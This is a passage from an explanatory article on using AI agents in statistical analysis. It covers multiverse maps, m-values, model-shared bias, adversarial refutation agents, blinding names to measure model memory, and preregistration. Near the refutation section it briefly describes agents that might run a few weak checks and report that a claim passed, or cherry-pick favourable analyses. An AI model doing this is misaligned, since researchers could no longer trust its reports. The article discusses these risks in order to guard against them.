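The map's common forks are also more reliable than its total number of forks. When Balaji and colleagues rebuilt the map from scratch, all 40 forks that more than ten analyses had reached appeared again, but repeated runs on identical input gave totals from 281 to 317. Charting the 223 analyses cost $804, or about $3.60 each. The viewer hides whether each option would raise or lower a result, to stop people from choosing options that give the result they want. Nobody has yet tested whether the viewer helps readers.

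### How unusual is the reported result?

With a large collection of analyses, a reader can check where the reported one falls among them. Miao and colleagues call their method for doing this the Agentic Bootstrap. It resamples the analysis to see how much an estimate varies, whereas an ordinary bootstrap resamples the data. For the immigration question, they used their pool of 4,392 approved models, which 60 agents produced at a cost of about $100.

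They split the uncertainty in an estimate into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\beta) = \mathbb{E}_M\left[\operatorname{Var}_D(\hat\beta \mid M)\right] + \operatorname{Var}_M\left[\mathbb{E}_D(\hat\beta \mid M)\right]$$

Here $\hat\beta$ is the estimate, $D$ is the dataset and $M$ is the analysis path (the full set of choices). $\mathbb{E}$ is an average and $\operatorname{Var}$ a variance, each taken over the variable in its subscript, and "$\mid M$" means the path stays fixed. The first term is how much the estimate would vary from one sample of people to another, averaged over all the paths. Standard errors measure this kind of variation. The second term is how much the estimate, averaged over samples, would vary from one path to another. The rough sum that gave a wider interval for Cunningham's 15 agents was a simple version of this formula.

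In the immigration data, the estimates spread about 2.8 times as widely as a single confidence interval. If both spreads are roughly bell-shaped, the choice of analysis accounts for about 89% of the total variance. That figure is probably somewhat too high, because with only one dataset, some of the difference between analyses is sampling noise.

For any reported result $t_0$, Miao and colleagues then calculate an m-value:

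$$m = 2\min\left\{P(T \le t_0),\ P(T \ge t_0)\right\}$$

$T$ is the result of a path drawn at random from the pool, and $P$ denotes probability. About 2.5% of the pool had a Z statistic of 2.9 or more, so a report with a Z of 2.9 would have an m-value of about 0.05. Unlike a p-value, which concerns other datasets the researchers might have had, an m-value concerns other analyses of the dataset they have.

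One human analysis from an anti-immigration team had a Z statistic of −12.2, which gives a tiny p-value, but its m-value was 0.03, meaning that few of the agents' analyses came out that way. Of the significant human results, 40% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with 16.7% of the agents' significant results. As with the human results overall, either selective reporting or a difference in methods could explain this.

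The pool also depended on the prompt, which listed seven things for the agents to vary: the outcome, the immigration measure, the statistical method, the sample, the period, the construction of variables and the controls. Other choices could vary only if an agent happened to think of them.

### When the analysts share a model

A pool of agent analyses shows what particular agents do when given particular prompts. In an invented example, 90% of the analyses using the stock of immigrants give a negative estimate, compared with 30% of those using the flow. If the agents use stocks 80% of the time, 78% of the pool will be negative. If they use stocks only 20% of the time, 42% will be. The two pools differ only in how often the agents use each measure. So although 71% of the real pool was negative, that doesn't mean there is a 71% chance that immigration reduces support for welfare.

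Miao and colleagues checked whether their results depended on one model's habits by building a second pool with Codex and GPT-5.4 instead of Claude. The human results ranked very similarly with either pool (a correlation of 0.93), and 93% of them fell on the same side of the 0.05 m-value threshold. This is good evidence that the m-values don't just reflect Claude's quirks. But models from different companies are trained on much of the same published research, so if most researchers in a field favour one measure, both models may tend to choose it too.

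Default runs may vary even less. In the farming trial, an agent without an assigned side nearly always chose the same options.

In Gao and Xiao's grids, every combination counts once, however popular it is, so the result depends on how the agent divides up the options. If it lists three variants of one estimator and one of another, the first gets three times the weight. Gao and Xiao had one agent rate the options for each paper and didn't repeat the ratings, so they can't say how much another agent's list would have changed the results. When they put back the original authors' options that the agent had excluded, average support rose only from 23% to 26%.

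Reporting the results separately for each option of an influential choice is safer than reporting one overall share. A summary such as "mostly negative with stocks, mostly positive with flows" remains true whichever measure the agents choose more often.

Such a breakdown can't reveal a mistake that every analysis shares. For example, all four analyses of the web page assume that the shop assigned users to pages at random. If it didn't, all four could be biased in the same direction.

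### Asking an agent to break the claim

Fa and Culjak (2026) argue in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* that agents should look for ways a claim could fail before anyone publishes it. Like Posit, they contrast data analysis with software, where tests can eliminate faulty versions. An agent that keeps reanalysing the same data mostly adds to the number of plausible explanations, because only a new experiment can rule many of them out.

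One proposal is that researchers who use agents on observational data should report their best attempt to refute their own result. Journals could also require a runnable copy of the analysis, and reviewers could use an agent to challenge it. Few researchers used to test their own results thoroughly because each extra check took time, but that is much less of an obstacle with agents.

For the web page, an agent could check whether the two groups had bought equally often before they saw either page, if the purchases file goes back that far. It could also test whether the assignment was random, which would lead it to the ten staff accounts that all saw the old page. The multiverse contains only combinations of a window and an exclusion rule, so it would include neither check.

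Fa and Culjak's own demonstration is weaker than their argument. They gave two agents the same American health survey. Agent A had to produce evidence that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and Agent B had to find no link. The agents reported their results in different units, but they are easy to compare:

| | Change in depression score (0–27) per 10 nmol/L of vitamin D | 95% interval |
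|---|---|---|
| Agent A | −0.045 | −0.068 to −0.023 |
| Agent B | +0.005 | −0.050 to +0.060 |

Agent B's interval includes Agent A's estimate, so Agent B's analysis was too imprecise to rule out the effect Agent A found, although Fa and Culjak call the conclusions conflicting. The prompts also determined many of the choices. For example, Agent B was prompted to ignore the survey's sampling design in its main model and to adjust for very little.

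Attempts to refute a claim also need safeguards. An agent that runs enough checks will probably find one that a sound claim fails, just as someone who runs enough analyses will probably find a favourable one. An agent could also run a few weak checks and report that the claim passed. Fa and Culjak cite an agent system called POPPER, which runs a series of tests and combines the results to limit how often it accepts a false hypothesis. But POPPER uses only existing databases, so it can't carry out the new experiment that Fa and Culjak think matters most. Another useful safeguard would be to plant a fault in a copy of the analysis and see whether the agent finds it.

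### Hiding the names in the data

An agent's conclusion may also come from somewhere other than the data. Cuccarese (2026), in *Epistemic Blinding*, describes a way to measure how much of an answer comes from the model's memory:

1. Find the columns with names the model may know, such as genes or companies.
2. Replace each name with a code, and use the same code in every file.
3. Look for other features that would give a name away, then rescale, group or remove them.
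4. Shuffle the rows.
5. Give the coded and the named versions to the same model in separate, fresh sessions, and compare the answers.
6. Translate the codes back into names.

In one test, Claude received data on 100 genes and had to rank the 20 best drug targets for colorectal cancer using only the features supplied. When it could see the gene names, it ranked KRAS, a well-known cancer gene, first and cited its "proven therapeutic tractability via covalent RAS inhibitors", although the data contained nothing about such drugs. When the same gene was labeled Gene_088, Claude ranked it fifth. SCN1A, which is less well known in colorectal cancer, ranked eleventh with its name and second without it.

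Across four cancers, hiding the names changed an average of 16% of the top 20 candidates. The change was 10% for a leukaemia whose data clearly separated the candidates and 25% for a brain cancer whose data didn't, which suggests that the model relied more on memory when the data was less informative. When Claude picked 20 undervalued companies from the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, hiding the stock symbols changed an average of 35% of the list over five trials.

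Blinding shows the influence of memory but not which answer is better. Drugs that target KRAS exist, and a researcher choosing a target might want the model to use that fact. Both versions of the cancer lists contained the same number of targets with approved drugs, so the test gives no reason to prefer either. Cuccarese does not claim that the blinded answers are more accurate.

The 16% is also a rough measure of memory, because the cancer comparison ran each version only once. Two runs with the names visible might also have produced different lists. Running each version several times would show how much of the change was normal variation between runs. The S&P 500 result is more convincing because some companies moved in the same direction in four of the five trials.

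Claude may also have relied partly on memory despite the blinding. Cuccarese warns that a mutation rate of 42% in colorectal cancer effectively identifies KRAS, and Claude cited that rate when it ranked Gene_088. All the tests used Claude, and other models may rely on memory to a different degree.

The web-page owner could use a simpler version by labelling the pages A and B. The agent could still pick the smallest p-value, but it couldn't favour the new page because it wouldn't know which page was new.

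### Fixing the plan in advance

Researchers can also limit their own choices by preregistering a study, which means depositing a dated plan before they see the results. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that the low cost of experiments on AI agents makes a plan more necessary, although some critics see little point in one when an experiment costs $1 and takes 30 seconds. As the critics point out, expensive experiments discourage people from searching for a favourable result, but that deterrent disappears when another attempt costs almost nothing.

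The plan can specify which quantity to estimate, how to score predictions, or which alternative analyses to run, and it doesn't have to centre on p-values. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* concedes that a dishonest researcher can always lie, but argues that a dated plan makes lying riskier and easier to detect, especially if researchers also share their raw outputs and code.

That argument is strongest when the data don't exist yet. If they do, a user can have an agent run 100 analyses in private, register the best one and then run it again as if for the first time. The registration date shows when the user deposited the plan, but not what the user had already seen. The web-page owner could register "14 days, staff removed" after seeing the p-value of 0.025, and readers would find that the final analysis matched the plan exactly.

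A plan guarantees more if the agent can't access the results. The shop could ask someone else to keep the purchases file until the owner has deposited the plan. Gao and Xiao instead used a rule that barred the agents that prepared the data from testing the effect under study. This protects against an agent adjusting the data to suit the answer, but outsiders have to trust that the researchers enforced the rule.

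The owner could also let the agent explore half of the users and save the other half for the registered test, but this makes a real effect harder to detect. If the purchase rates in the second half were the same as in the full data, the p-value would be about 0.11 instead of 0.025. Testing the plan on the next 800 visitors would avoid this problem, and might take a busy shop only a few days.

Even a plan written in good faith usually specifies only one analysis. The 73 teams in the immigration study submitted plans before running their models, and their results still varied widely. The owner could therefore register all four analyses along with a rule for interpreting them, such as calling the new page a success only if at least three of the four tests are significant. In the original data, only one test was significant, so the new page would not have counted as a success.
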